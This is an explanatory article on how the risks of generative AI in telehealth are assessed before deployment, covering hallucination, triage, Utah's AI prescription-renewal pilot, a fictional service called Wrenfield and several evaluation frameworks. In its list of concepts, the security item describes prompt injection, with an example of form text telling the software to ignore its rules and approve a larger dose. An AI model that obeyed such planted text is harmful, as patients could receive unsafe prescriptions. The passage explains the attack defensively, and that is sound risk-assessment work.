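# Responsible use of generative AI in telehealth: how risk is assessed before clinical deployment

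## Telehealth, generative AI and the decision to deploy

Telehealth is health care delivered at a distance, such as a video call with a specialist, a message to a nurse or a home blood-pressure cuff that sends readings to a clinic. Telehealth providers have begun to add generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or sound. They mostly use large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers can use these models to answer a patient's message, advise someone with a fever whether to go to hospital or, so far in one US state, renew a prescription.

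Someone has to judge whether such a system is safe enough to deploy, preferably before patients depend on it, but people disagree about how. Ethicists tend to consider how a clinic would use the system, while device regulators look at the purpose for which the maker sells it. Utah, the state with the prescription renewals, has tried treating the software somewhat like a new practitioner, with supervision that loosens over time.

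### Care at a distance

*Telehealth Interventions to Improve Chronic Disease*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes live (synchronous) telehealth as typically a two-way audio and video link between a patient and a clinician or between two clinicians, such as stroke specialists at different hospitals discussing a transfer. The American Medical Association's *Telehealth resource center* also counts telephone calls.

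In asynchronous telehealth, or store-and-forward, one side records something, such as a photograph of a rash or a list of symptoms, and the other side reviews it later. The American Medical Association counts online visits as asynchronous telehealth when they take place through a patient portal, the private website or app where a clinic's patients see their results and write to staff. Clinicians use these visits partly to judge whether a patient needs to come in. CalTRC, a Californian telehealth resource centre, defines remote patient monitoring as the use of a device or app to collect health data from a person in one place and transmit them to a provider in another. Language models fit most easily into asynchronous messaging, where much of the clinician's information is already text.

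A clinician working remotely cannot physically examine the patient, for example by pressing on a sore abdomen or listening to the chest. Temperature, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level are available only if the patient owns the right device and uses it properly, though remote monitoring partly fills this gap. With messaging, the clinician also cannot ask quick follow-up questions or see the patient, and so may miss signs that would be visible on a video call, such as grey skin and breathlessness.

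The medical record is sometimes missing in telehealth, as it is in in-person care. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), emergency and urgent-care clinicians frequently prescribe without a full history. They rely on Surescripts, a pharmacy data network, or on what the patient remembers, and researchers have linked that reliance to prescription discrepancies, particularly for people who take many medicines. The department adds that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests with limited review of recent tests, though it acknowledges that precise national data are lacking. The department has an interest in this comparison because the state's renewal pilot looks better when compared with hurried doctors. Even so, the memorandum is a fair warning against comparing software with an ideal visit that many patients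 never get.

### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she has had a dry cough for two weeks. She takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine that is well known to cause a dry cough in some patients. The clinic's software passes her message to a language model, along with instructions from the company that built the product and perhaps parts of her record. The software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns the tokens into numbers and runs the numbers through a very large calculation.

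The calculation has billions of adjustable settings. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the calculation predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Further training on examples of good answers and on ratings makes useful replies more likely. The settings then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

The model outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. Suppose, to simplify, that the reply so far reads "Your cough may come from" and there are only two possible next tokens, "your" at 70% (on the way to "your blood-pressure tablets") and "a" at 30% (on the way to "a lingering cold"). The software draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the reply. Many current models first generate a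 long stretch of working-out in the same way, then build the reply on it.

The same question can get different answers mainly because of the random draw. Each token affects the ones that follow, so a single early draw can change the rest of the reply. With odds of 70 to 30, ten patients who sent the identical message would all get the same explanation less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A product maker can remove most of this variation by having the software always choose the most likely token. The answer may still change if the patient words her question differently, the product maker edits the instructions, or the developer replaces the model. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that this variability makes it harder to evaluate generative AI for safety and to be sure that its performance will not decline later.

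The basic procedure does not check whether the reply is true. A hallucination is content with no basis in the facts or in the patient's record. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) traces hallucinations to the way these systems predict plausible words. It describes a case in which someone asked for the source of a claim about the behaviour of ticks, and the software returned a complete but fake reference to a paper by known experts. For the patient with the cough, a hallucination might be a statement that last month's kidney test was normal when her record contains no such test.

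An omission is needed content left out of a reply, such as an accurate and friendly paragraph about colds that doesn't mention lisinopril. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader must already know what the reply should contain. The Academy has a related concern that patients with similar symptoms may get identical replies that ignore their different histories. To reduce hallucinations, it suggests running two models on the same problem and comparing the results, or checking the output against verified sources. Checking against the patient's record would expose the invented kidney test, but it would do little to catch the missing mention of lisinopril unless someone had written down beforehand what a reply about a cough must cover.

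### Drafting, advising and acting alone

How much these faults matter depends on what happens to the text next. In drafting, the model produces a reply that a clinician reads, edits and sends. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians use AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% covers AI of any sort and includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. All these figures are self-reported.

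When generative AI gives advice, its words go straight to the patient. The best figures cover general chatbots, so they measure public demand for such advice better than its use in telehealth services. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in May that 29% of American adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In June, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 25% of adults had used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The second use is a form of triage, and a telehealth company that offers it under its own name gives patients a further reason to rely on it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 35% of physicians would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret new symptoms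 before a visit.

An AI acts alone when its output takes effect before anyone reviews it, as when software sends a prescription straight to a pharmacy. This is still rare. Utah's pilot, run by the company Doctronic, received 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The number of renewals that no physician saw first may be even lower, because Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that doctors were reviewing every order during the pilot's initial phase.

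The same model, with the same faults, could serve in all of these roles. The roles differ in human oversight, meaning review by a person who can change or stop the output, and in whether that review happens before or after the output takes effect.

### Risk as severity and likelihood

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose a service handles 10,000 messages about symptoms a year. Its software over-triages 500 patients by advising a same-day visit they don't need, and assessors score the harm (a lost morning, a fee) as 1. It also under-triages one patient, who has the first signs of a heart attack, by advising them to wait until Monday, and assessors score that harm as 1,000. The risk is 500 × 1 = 500 for over-triage and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 for under-triage, which is twice as high even though it happens only once a year.

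The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to get. Scoring the heart attack at 400 would reverse the ranking, and no calculation can settle which score is right. Likelihood is hard to estimate when an error is rare. An error that occurs once in 10,000 messages has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500, so a clean result is very weak evidence about the mistake that matters most. A team would have to review about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

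If a clinician reads every reply before it is sent and catches seven in ten dangerous errors, the likelihood of the heart-attack mistake falls from 1 in 10,000 to 0.3 in 10,000. Its score falls from 1,000 to 300, below the score for over-triage. The case for drafting tools depends heavily on whether clinicians with full inboxes actually catch that many errors.

A risk score also needs a comparator, meaning the care that assessors measure the system against. The clinician handling the renewal queue misses things too. KFF found in March 2026 that, among people who had used AI for health information, 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% cited not having a regular provider. Without a chatbot, some of them might get no advice.

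### Who can say yes or no

Four parties can stop a system before it reaches patients. The model developer trains the foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, and can withhold it or forbid medical uses in its terms. The product maker turns the model into health software by writing its instructions, choosing which parts of the record it receives, and deciding the purpose for which the software will be sold. The provider organisation, meaning the clinic, hospital or telehealth company, decides whether to use the product with its own patients, and in which role. A public authority may have to give permission or may be able to withdraw it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), Utah's AI office "retains the absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks.

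None of these parties has complete information. The developer knows how it trained the model but does not know the patients. MedTech Dive reported that a product maker building on another company's model may find it difficult to know how that model works, as may the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The provider organisation knows its patients and staff best but often has the least technical access. A public authority may never review a tool, so it can reach patients without approval. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market perform only tasks that do not trigger device rules.

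The parties have also not settled who is responsible for what. ATA Action (2026), the trade organisation affiliated with the American Telemedicine Association, asked the US health department to divide responsibilities among developers, deploying organisations and clinicians according to how much control each has. It said that providers remain ultimately responsible for clinical decisions, and asked for legal protection for clinicians and developers who follow the rules. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well over time but, in her experience, do not always do so. Clinicians can reject a draft but often have little say over the purchase of the tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted or to take responsibility when their practice adopts AI.

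### A fictional service

Wrenfield is a fictional telehealth company, used here to compare different ways of judging risk. It looks after adults with long-term conditions, mostly through written messages that its nurses and doctors answer. It has bought messaging software from a product maker, which built it on another company's foundation model. The software receives the patient's message, her medication list, notes by Wrenfield's staff and the results of laboratory tests that Wrenfield ordered. It receives nothing from other clinics. Wrenfield can run the software in three configurations.

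- Configuration A drafts replies. When the patient with the cough writes in, the software produces a draft, and a nurse edits it and sends it under the nurse's own name.
- Configuration B tells patients how urgent their symptoms are. The same patient gets one of four answers within seconds: emergency care now, a visit within a day, a routine appointment, or care at home. Nurses read a sample of these exchanges the following week.
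- Configuration C renews existing prescriptions alone. The patient asks for another 90 days of lisinopril and answers a few questions, and the software applies its rules and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It cannot start a medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug, the same limits that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets for the real pilot.

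Configuration C may be less routine than it looks. The American College of Physicians, objecting to Utah's pilot, pointed out that a renewal may require reviewing recent symptoms, laboratory monitoring, drug interactions and whether the patient takes the drug as directed, and that a doctor may notice a complication when handling a refill request. Wrenfield's patient may not think to mention a cough on a form about blood-pressure tablets. Lisinopril also requires periodic blood tests of kidney function and potassium, and if another clinic ordered hers, the software has no results to apply its rules to.

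## The responsible-use lens: judging how a system is used

A review of Wrenfield's software alone would miss the differences between its three configurations. In *Large language models and generative AI in telehealth*, Pool, Indulska and Sadiq (2024) of the University of Queensland proposed judging how a system is used. Their paper in the medical informatics journal JAMIA is a scoping review, which maps the published research on a topic without combining the results into one estimate.

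They define responsible use as using an AI system in an ethical and trustworthy way that contributes to people's goals for it. Use includes the work around the system and the organisation's supporting practices. At Wrenfield, that covers how a nurse checks a draft, who is told about a bad one, and what staff tell patients about the software.

A service can fail either half of the definition. A nurse who sends forty drafts an hour unread replies quickly, but nobody should trust the replies, while a nurse who rewrites every draft from scratch is safe but gains nothing from the tool. The definition also does not specify whose goals count, which matters if the company wants fewer nurses and the patient wants a careful answer. Pool and colleagues partly address this by making benefit to patients and clinicians a separate concept.

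### Ten concepts

The concepts come from two documents. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements for it. The Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) has eight voluntary principles that cover much the same topics.

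The European group put human agency and human oversight under one heading, and the Australian list does the same with privacy and security. Pool and colleagues separated both pairs. Separating privacy from security is useful in telehealth because a clinic can protect its messages from hackers and still misuse them itself. Only the Australian list has a separate heading for contestability, while the European group placed redress under accountability.

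Pool and colleagues rely on these documents for most of their definitions. Applied to a telehealth service, the ten concepts are as follows.

- Beneficial outcomes are improvements in health and wellbeing for patients, clinicians and society, including the environment. The woman with the cough benefits if she learns sooner that lisinopril may be causing it. A faster reply about colds is no benefit to her.
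- Fairness and inclusiveness mean that people can use the service, and get equally good care from it, whatever their age, disability, language or background. Software that judges urgency well from fluent English and badly from a message with many spelling mistakes would fail here.
- Privacy protection limits what health data a service collects, who sees them and what they do with them. A nurse who pastes a patient's message into a public chatbot may break the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Pool and colleagues call HIPAA a state-level law, but it is federal, so the duty applies to Wrenfield in every US state.
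- Transparency and explainability mean that patients know when they are dealing with AI and can learn the main reasons for its output. In configuration B, Wrenfield might tell a patient that software assessed her symptoms and that her breathlessness led to the advice. The second part is hard to do honestly, because a language model's account of its own reasons is more generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the advice.
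- Contestability is a timely way to challenge the use or the result of a system that significantly affects someone. A patient whose renewal the software refuses could have a pharmacist or doctor look at it again.
- Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed decisions. A patient has less of it if she cannot reach a nurse except through the chatbot, and a nurse has less if the clinic expects her to approve every draft.
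- Reliability and safety mean that the system consistently does what it is for, without unreasonable risk and with a fallback for failures. Two patients who describe the same chest pain in different words should get the same urgency.
- Security is protection against attack. In a prompt injection, someone puts text into the model's input to make it misbehave, for example by writing in the renewal form that the software should ignore its rules and approve a larger dose.
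- Human oversight, in configuration B, comes from the nurses who read a sample of exchanges the following week. They may spot a pattern of bad advice, but too late for the patient with the heart attack.
- Accountability means that identifiable people answer for the outcomes. If a renewal harms someone, she should be able to find out whether Wrenfield, the product maker or the model developer is responsible, and for which part.

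### One model, different results

The best argument for judging how a system is used is that the same model can do well in one workflow and badly in another. *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), from Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC), gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it. The risk is low, but it grows if the chatbot runs unsupervised day and night and takes harder questions. The centre concludes that each use needs its own checks.

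A randomised experiment supports this. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

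When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In another case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

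Developers have since released much stronger models, and a model that asks better follow-up questions might close some of the gap, so the percentages are a poor guide to a service launched today. But because the experiment kept the models and scenarios the same and changed only the source of the information, it isolates the effect of that source, which a product test cannot do. Configuration B depends on patients to supply that information.

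*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients in 16 clinics, where a language model checked clinical officers' notes as they wrote them and gave them advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of this advice from cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated 42 of them unsafe or somewhat unsafe. The officers were free to ignore the advice. Independent reviewers found no serious adverse event caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The tool didn't clearly help patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

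The Kenyan trial and the British experiment used different tasks and different people, so comparing them can't prove that the workflow caused the different results. But if 42 in 1,000 pieces of advice are unsafe, it matters whether a trained officer or a patient receives them. Separate evidence addresses how often clinicians catch such errors.

Judging use gets harder when one tool has many uses. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Scout, a tool that 2,635 people at Duke University's health system used to complete 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Users wrote 46,485 distinct prompts to find facts in a patient's record, summarise it, evaluate something in it or draft a note. A test of how well Scout finds facts would be weak evidence of how well it drafts notes, and no committee could review every use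 in advance.

The product itself still needs review. If a model often invents test results, careful nurses will reduce the harm, but they can't fix the model. It would also be wasteful for hundreds of clinics to look for the same defect separately. The responsible-use lens is most useful for what a product review leaves out.

### What the 2024 review found

Pool and colleagues searched eight databases and repositories and found 379 records. After removing duplicates, they had 321 records, read 76 in full and included 20. All 20 dated from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Only five were empirical. The paper's table lists the other fifteen as twelve letters or viewpoints and three reviews.

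The authors then checked each of the 20 papers against the ten concepts. They marked a concept as peripheral if a paper mentioned it without measuring it or working out what it meant. Benefit came up in 19 papers but was peripheral in 15. Nine papers discussed reliability and safety, four of them with empirical evidence. Three mentioned fairness, two mentioned privacy, and four raised security or accountability, always in passing. No paper examined transparency, human agency, human oversight or contestability in depth.

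Researchers had often done the least testing on benefit, the concept they discussed most. Most of the 19 papers on benefit were predictions that language models would help.

The few empirical studies are more informative. Jo and colleagues studied CareCall, a South Korean public health chatbot. Its users wanted a direct link to the emergency services, but its developers hesitated because they weren't sure it would recognise an emergency reliably. Jeong's team built a health question-answering system that did worse than a simpler model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but seemed to better understand what people meant. Pool and colleagues took this as a reason not to rely on technical scores alone. In Alanzi's study, health professionals in Saudi Arabia felt liable for decisions made with ChatGPT but were unsure who would be responsible if it was wrong.

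The gaps in this literature are weaker evidence about practice than about research. Pool and colleagues excluded government reports, technical standards and other material outside academic publishing, and a clinic's rules for checking AI drafts are more likely to be in an internal policy than in a journal. The review shows that researchers had not studied oversight by the end of 2023, but some clinics may still have been overseeing AI use well.

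### Sociotechnical structural assurance

Pool and colleagues propose three directions for research. One, on beneficial outcomes, concerns how clinicians use a model's output to make better-informed decisions and how regular use affects their skills. Another, on human-centred values and rights, covers human agency, transparency, fairness, privacy and contestability. It includes difficult problems, such as deciding which definition of fairness suits a particular service when several mathematical definitions conflict with one another.

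The third direction, sociotechnical structural assurance, is the paper's most original idea. Structural assurance comes from research on online business. People send their card details to a shop they have never visited because protections such as encryption, a refund policy and consumer law cover the sale. Pool and colleagues apply this to telehealth, where patients also deal remotely with people they may never meet. They call it sociotechnical because the protections are partly technical and partly institutional, and they group four concepts under it: reliability and safety, security, human oversight, and accountability.

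An update from the model developer could cause Wrenfield's drafts to stop reminding patients on lisinopril about their blood tests. Wrenfield could run a fixed set of test messages after every update, which might catch the change. If the tests miss it, a nurse might notice. Her report helps only if someone at Wrenfield is responsible for acting on it and can switch the software off. The contract with the product maker also has to specify who must fix the problem. If any one of these is missing, the drafts could omit the reminders for months.

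This is a better way to think about safety than relying on the nurse's vigilance. It is still a proposal, though, and Pool and colleagues did not test whether services with such arrangements harm fewer patients. They also note that strict accountability may discourage useful new services.

Later work has made the idea more concrete. The NAIC guidance recommends points at which a person can pause or shut down a system, and alternative ways to keep critical functions running when it fails. For Wrenfield, that would mean having enough staff to answer messages without the software. *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults*, a design for monitoring respiratory infections, includes audit trails of what the model wrote and rules for alerting a person to urgent symptoms. Its designers haven't yet tried it on patients.

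### How a patient can contest an answer

Contestability is probably the least developed of the ten concepts. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) pointed out that ethics guidelines name it without explaining what it is or how it should work. European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, but researchers knew little about whether the usual ways of challenging a human decision, such as an informal complaint, would suit a decision by software.

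*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* distinguishes contestability from voice and exit. Voice is influence over a system's purposes and conditions, as when Wrenfield's patients help decide whether to automate renewals at all. Exit is a practical way to avoid the system, such as asking a doctor for the renewal. Contestability is the ability to challenge a particular decision and have someone properly reconsider it. A service can offer one without the others. Consent doesn't provide contestability, because a patient who ticked a box agreeing to AI advice still needs someone to call when the advice looks wrong. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that a right to refuse AI means little unless the patient has a reasonable alternative.

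Quebec's health information law covers part of this. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, a health body must tell a person when it has made a decision about them based only on automated processing. On request, it must give the reasons and the information it used. The person can have that information corrected and present their case to a staff member who is able to review the decision.

Because of the word "exclusively", a rule like Quebec's would probably cover a refusal in configuration C, where no person takes part, but probably not a reply in configuration A, even if the nurse barely glanced at the draft. The Australian Government's *Contestability*, an assessment form for public bodies, has a wider test. Officials must state whether they will notify people when AI "materially influenced" an administrative action with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. That wording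 could cover a decision that a human signed.

In the interviews collected in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, patients said they should be able to question and correct an AI's judgement, and worried that nobody would take responsibility for its errors. Some health professionals surveyed for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* doubted that they would have the authority to challenge an AI's output, and suggested an independent body to support them.

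Sometimes the right objection is to the goal a system has been given. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* notes that, given the same facts, a model may favour different outcomes depending on whether its instructions side with an insurer, a hospital or a patient. A patient told to stay at home might have good reason to ask whether Wrenfield had instructed the software to limit same-day visits.

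Even a good appeals process in telehealth only helps patients who suspect that something is wrong. A patient knows at once when the software refuses a prescription renewal, but one who is wrongly reassured that she has a cold has no reason to object. Appeals therefore protect reasonably well against wrongful refusals but poorly against omissions and under-triage, which require other safeguards.

### No pass mark

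Wrenfield's managers could discuss all ten concepts, agree on every one and still not know whether to launch configuration B. The lens has no threshold for an acceptable rate of missed heart attacks and no standard for how much testing is enough. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the company that runs the Kenyan clinics audited 100 randomly chosen cases during early use of its first AI tool. That is a sensible start, but a sample that small would usually miss a rare error. Two assessors using the lens could still disagree about whether the audit was enough.

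It also has no weights for concepts that conflict. If Wrenfield's software received records from other clinics, it could detect a kidney test that it now misses, which would make renewals safer but expose more of the patient's private data. The European guidelines have the same gap. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, note that the guidelines leave conflicts between principles to reasoned reflection. That may be unavoidable in a general document, but the decision then depends on the judgement of whoever makes it, and at Wrenfield a sales target may influence that person.

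Pool and colleagues used the lens's ten concepts to sort the literature and find research questions. They did not propose the lens as a test for deployment, and it would be a mistake for a company to treat a discussion of the ten headings as a safety assessment.

Another weakness is that the review skipped expert consultation, an optional last step in its method. The stated reasons were that the subject was new and suitable experts were hard to reach. As a result, the concepts come from general AI ethics, and none is specific to care at a distance. A telehealth nurse might have asked what the software does when a patient with chest pain stops replying, or how it knows where to send an ambulance. Those questions fit under reliability and safety, but nothing in the lens prompts anyone to ask them. *Framework for considering the use of generative AI for health* (de Vere Hunt, Jin and Linos,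 2025) did draw on expert interviews and two roundtables, but it covers health care in general.

The evidence behind the review is also old for such a fast-moving technology. Jeong's system used GPT-2, a 2019 model. Later studies have filled some of the gaps, especially on benefit and reliability, where there are now large randomised trials, including those in Britain and Kenya. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies on drafting replies to patients. It reported that the drafts were empathetic and comparable in quality to those of human experts, but performance was inconsistent, few services used the tools, and practical guidelines on disclosure and accountability were still lacking.

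Privacy and security remain neglected in evaluations. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies published up to January 2025. Of these, 143 measured accuracy, two measured privacy protection and none measured security. The review counted 93 studies under fairness and inclusiveness, but its coding for that category included terms such as "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study of whether answers were short enough could be included in that total.

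Researchers who write about ethics now pay more attention to some of the missing concepts. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* covered 27 papers, of which seven dealt mainly with bias and fairness, four with transparency, and four with accountability and law. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Pool and colleagues because the reviewers selected papers about ethics. The figures are also counts of papers that discuss a problem, which is much easier than showing that a clinic has solved it.

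Both documents behind the lens have since led to more practical guidance for organisations. In 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. In October 2025 the Australian Government published the National AI Centre's guidance as an updated and simplified successor to its principles. The guidance has six practices, one of which is to make a specific person accountable for every AI system the organisation uses.

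## Checklists and risk lists for the organisation that deploys

Wrenfield's nurses work on weekdays from eight to six, so a patient who writes about chest tightness on Saturday morning gets no human reply until Monday. The product maker won't know this unless Wrenfield says so. Facts like these are the best reason to ask the provider organisation to assess the risk. It knows how old and ill its patients are, which languages they write in, and whom a nurse can call when a message looks worrying. The non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns in *AI Governance* that outside testing laboratories can fall short when their test conditions don't resemble real patients and care settings.

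The provider organisation may also be biased, since it has often negotiated a price and promised savings by the time it assesses a product. According to *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), from the American Hospital Association, most health systems have some form of AI governance, but many could do more to block bad decisions. A written assessment method helps a little, because the people who want the product have to write down their reasons.

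### Finding and ranking what could go wrong

An assessor first needs a list of possible harms. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew one up for public health in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*. They held 90-minute online sessions about vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence with ten professionals, such as nurses and social workers, and ten members of the public who had looked for information on one of these subjects. Participants saw example answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, then suggested what might go wrong.

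The researchers sorted the suggestions into 11 risks under four dimensions:

- Risks to individuals are poor support, reinforced biases and new barriers to seeking help.
- Risks to human-centred care are lost trust in clinicians, missed chances to offer help, and impersonal care.
- Risks to information ecosystems are worse information overall, weaker critical thinking and unequal access.
- Risks to technology accountability are unclear rules and breaches of privacy.

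Each risk comes with questions for discussion, including one about how a system might check in with people as professionals do. Of the four instruments described here, this one comes closest to addressing the telehealth nurse's worry about a patient with chest pain who stops replying.

The sessions uncovered problems that an accuracy test would probably miss. A social worker doubted that her clients would phrase a question well enough to get a useful answer. In another session, a specialist said an answer about long-term opioid use had perhaps the most positive tone she had ever seen in material on the subject. None of the public participants objected to it. Wrenfield would therefore be unwise to test its software only with patients or only with nurses.

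The taxonomy came from 20 Americans discussing three subjects, so it can't be complete, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it is. They offer it for reflection rather than compliance, and they want teams to ask first whether a language model suits the task. It doesn't score the 11 risks, so Wrenfield can't use it to decide which to deal with first.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, give scores. They borrow harm reduction from drug policy, where needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop first. They argue that patients and clinicians will use language models anyway, and that a ban would lead them to hide it. They built the framework from published research and invented cases. In one case, a hurried doctor signs an AI-written discharge summary that lists a stopped medicine as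 continued, and the patient is readmitted to hospital.

They recommend that institutions approve specific tools, define prohibited uses, train staff and have a clinician check all clinically relevant output. They also suggest anonymous staff surveys about unapproved use. These would be useful at Wrenfield, where managers might otherwise never learn that nurses paste messages into a public chatbot.

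The scores run from 0 to 10 and weight a harm's prevalence and severity equally. Misinformation scores 8 for patients and 7 for clinicians, privacy 9 and 8, and unclear liability 4 and 8. The table gives only the combined score, so a reader can't tell whether an 8 reflects a common harm or a severe one. If the two ratings are averaged, a rare fatal error (prevalence 1, severity 10) scores 5.5, the same as a frequent minor harm (prevalence 8, severity 3).

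The evidence behind the scores is also uneven. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to over 60% on open-ended cases, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson used the higher-risk figure. For privacy, they cite the 133 million US health records breached in 2023, a total for health data breaches in general. They describe the scores as a way to set priorities, and a provider shouldn't use them for more than that.

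### Judging the replies and the evidence

RECAP is a short checklist for judging a chatbot's replies to patients. Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025), in *Generative AI in consumer health*, based it on their clinical experience and a selective reading of the literature. The letters stand for relevance, evidence-based, clarity, adaptability, and precision and safety. Reviewers check whether a reply addresses the patient's question, follows current guidelines, uses plain language, suits the reader, and refers urgent or uncertain cases to a professional.

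Tilton and colleagues illustrate each criterion with a passing and a failing reply from a hypothetical chatbot. "It's likely nothing serious. Wait and see" fails on safety. Advice that the patient may need a doctor within 48 hours passes on clarity, while "You could consider seeking professional attention soon" fails. The 48-hour reply is clearer, but it would be a terrible answer to someone having a heart attack. A friendly reply about colds to the woman on lisinopril could also pass on clarity, and a reviewer would mark it down on relevance only if they knew which medicines she took. RECAP is quick enough for a nurse to use on a weekly sample, if the nurse also sees the record.

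Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, address how much evidence a provider should have before launch. They reviewed 78 studies and grouped the reported outcomes into four dimensions of evaluation: technical performance, clinical validity, equity and workflow. They added governance as a fifth because the studies so often left it out. Only nine of the studies described any monitoring after deployment. They also compared their dimensions with six existing frameworks for evaluating or reporting on AI.

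They also sort systems into three risk tiers. Tier 1 covers administrative drafting and internal summaries. Tier 2 covers drafts that clinicians must sign off, so Wrenfield's configuration A belongs there. Tier 3 covers systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. Before launch, a Tier 3 system needs calibrated statements of confidence (answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten), a way to decline to answer, and a procedure for reporting incidents. A person must also sign off every output that directly influences a diagnosis or treatment.

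Configuration C can't meet the sign-off rule, however well it performs in tests, because its purpose is to renew prescriptions without a person. The rule is clear-cut, but the evidence behind it is thin. Only nine of the 78 studies took place in real clinical care, and Ferreira and Rosa present the requirements as provisional until someone tests them there. Providers in Europe should also check the paper's mapping to the EU AI Act, which lists Articles 9 to 15 under limited-risk systems, although those articles set requirements for high-risk ones.

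### What accreditors and public bodies ask for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and industry. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

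To follow the guidance, Wrenfield would put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep its board informed. It would ask the software's maker how the product was tested and whether the maker would validate it on a sample that resembles Wrenfield's patients. It would check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. The guidance is less definite about patients, who should be told about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate" and give consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that these phrases leave the hard questions unresolved.

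CHAI followed in May 2026 with eight playbooks on subjects such as impact assessment and managing outside suppliers. Days later the Joint Commission opened a voluntary certification for organisations, which does not validate their AI products. It is not entirely clear whether the programme suits a company like Wrenfield, because Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* states that any healthcare organisation may apply, while Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a programme for hospitals and health systems. The Joint Commission (2024) has a separate accreditation programme for telehealth, with standards for teaching clinicians and patients to use the platform and devices.

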